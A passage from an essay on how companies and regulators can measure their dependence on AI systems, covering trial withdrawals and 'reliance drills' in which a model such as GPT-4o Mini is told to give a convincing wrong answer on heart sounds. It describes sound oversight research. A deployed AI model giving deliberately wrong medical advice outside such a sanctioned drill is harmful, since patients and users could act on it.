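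A company testing its dependence on AI would similarly have to stop staff from using the system through personal accounts and make somebody responsible for the work. It should run the trial for at least one full cycle, including the end of the month if that is when the difficult cases arrive. The people who take over may also find errors that the system has been making, which would improve the company's estimate of the harm the system does as well as its estimate of what it would lose without it.

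Two weeks is still too short to show exactly how hard the system is to replace. Staff can work overtime for two weeks but not for a year, which would make the system look easier to replace than it is. They may also be slow at first because they are out of practice, and that would have the opposite effect.

The Federal Reserve allows exceptions, which managers must document and report to the bank's auditors, and suggests that smaller banks might rotate duties instead. Exceptions make dependence harder to measure because the easiest employee to excuse is the one whose absence would cause the most trouble. A company could easily exempt its most important AI system for the same reason, and test only the systems it already knew it could do without.

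### Drills with deliberate mistakes

Another kind of test leaves the AI system running but secretly adds mistakes to its advice to see whether users notice. Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024) propose this in *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*. They call someone over-reliant if that person tries to follow AI advice on a problem they would solve better alone.

In one example, GPT-4o Mini, a language model made by OpenAI, was instructed to give a convincing wrong answer to a question about heart sounds. It named a narrowed heart valve when the right answer was a hole between the heart's upper chambers. A medical student who accepted the answer would fail the drill. Companies already run similar drills with fake scam emails.

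The drill measures misplaced trust but not what an operator would lose without the system. A doctor who spots every planted mistake may still see fewer than half as many patients without AI. Another may accept the mistakes out of haste but do the work well alone. An operator deciding whether to revoke a system can use the drill to estimate the harm of keeping it, since unnoticed errors are part of that harm, but needs a trial withdrawal to estimate the loss from revoking it.

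Hunter and colleagues acknowledge that these drills have several drawbacks. A surprise drill during normal work is realistic, but a planted mistake could hurt a patient. Employees may become anxious about being tricked, start rejecting good advice, or switch to AI tools that their employer doesn't monitor. In some settings, such as the control of nuclear weapons, Hunter and colleagues would allow drills only in a separate training environment.

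Trial withdrawals need similar limits. If even a brief loss of the system could be dangerous, staff can duplicate a sample of the AI's work while it continues to handle the real cases. The operator can then compare their speed and accuracy with the AI's without putting anyone at risk, though staff may behave differently when they know their answers won't count. If the danger is moderate, the operator can first agree on the number of errors or delays that would end the trial, then withdraw the system from a few randomly chosen teams.

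A company cannot find out this way what would happen if its competitors lost the system on the same day. A regulator could organise a joint exercise in which several firms switch to their named alternatives at once, to test whether the suppliers could serve them all. This would cost more than separate tests and require suppliers to take part, but it could reveal a shortage that none of the firms had planned for.
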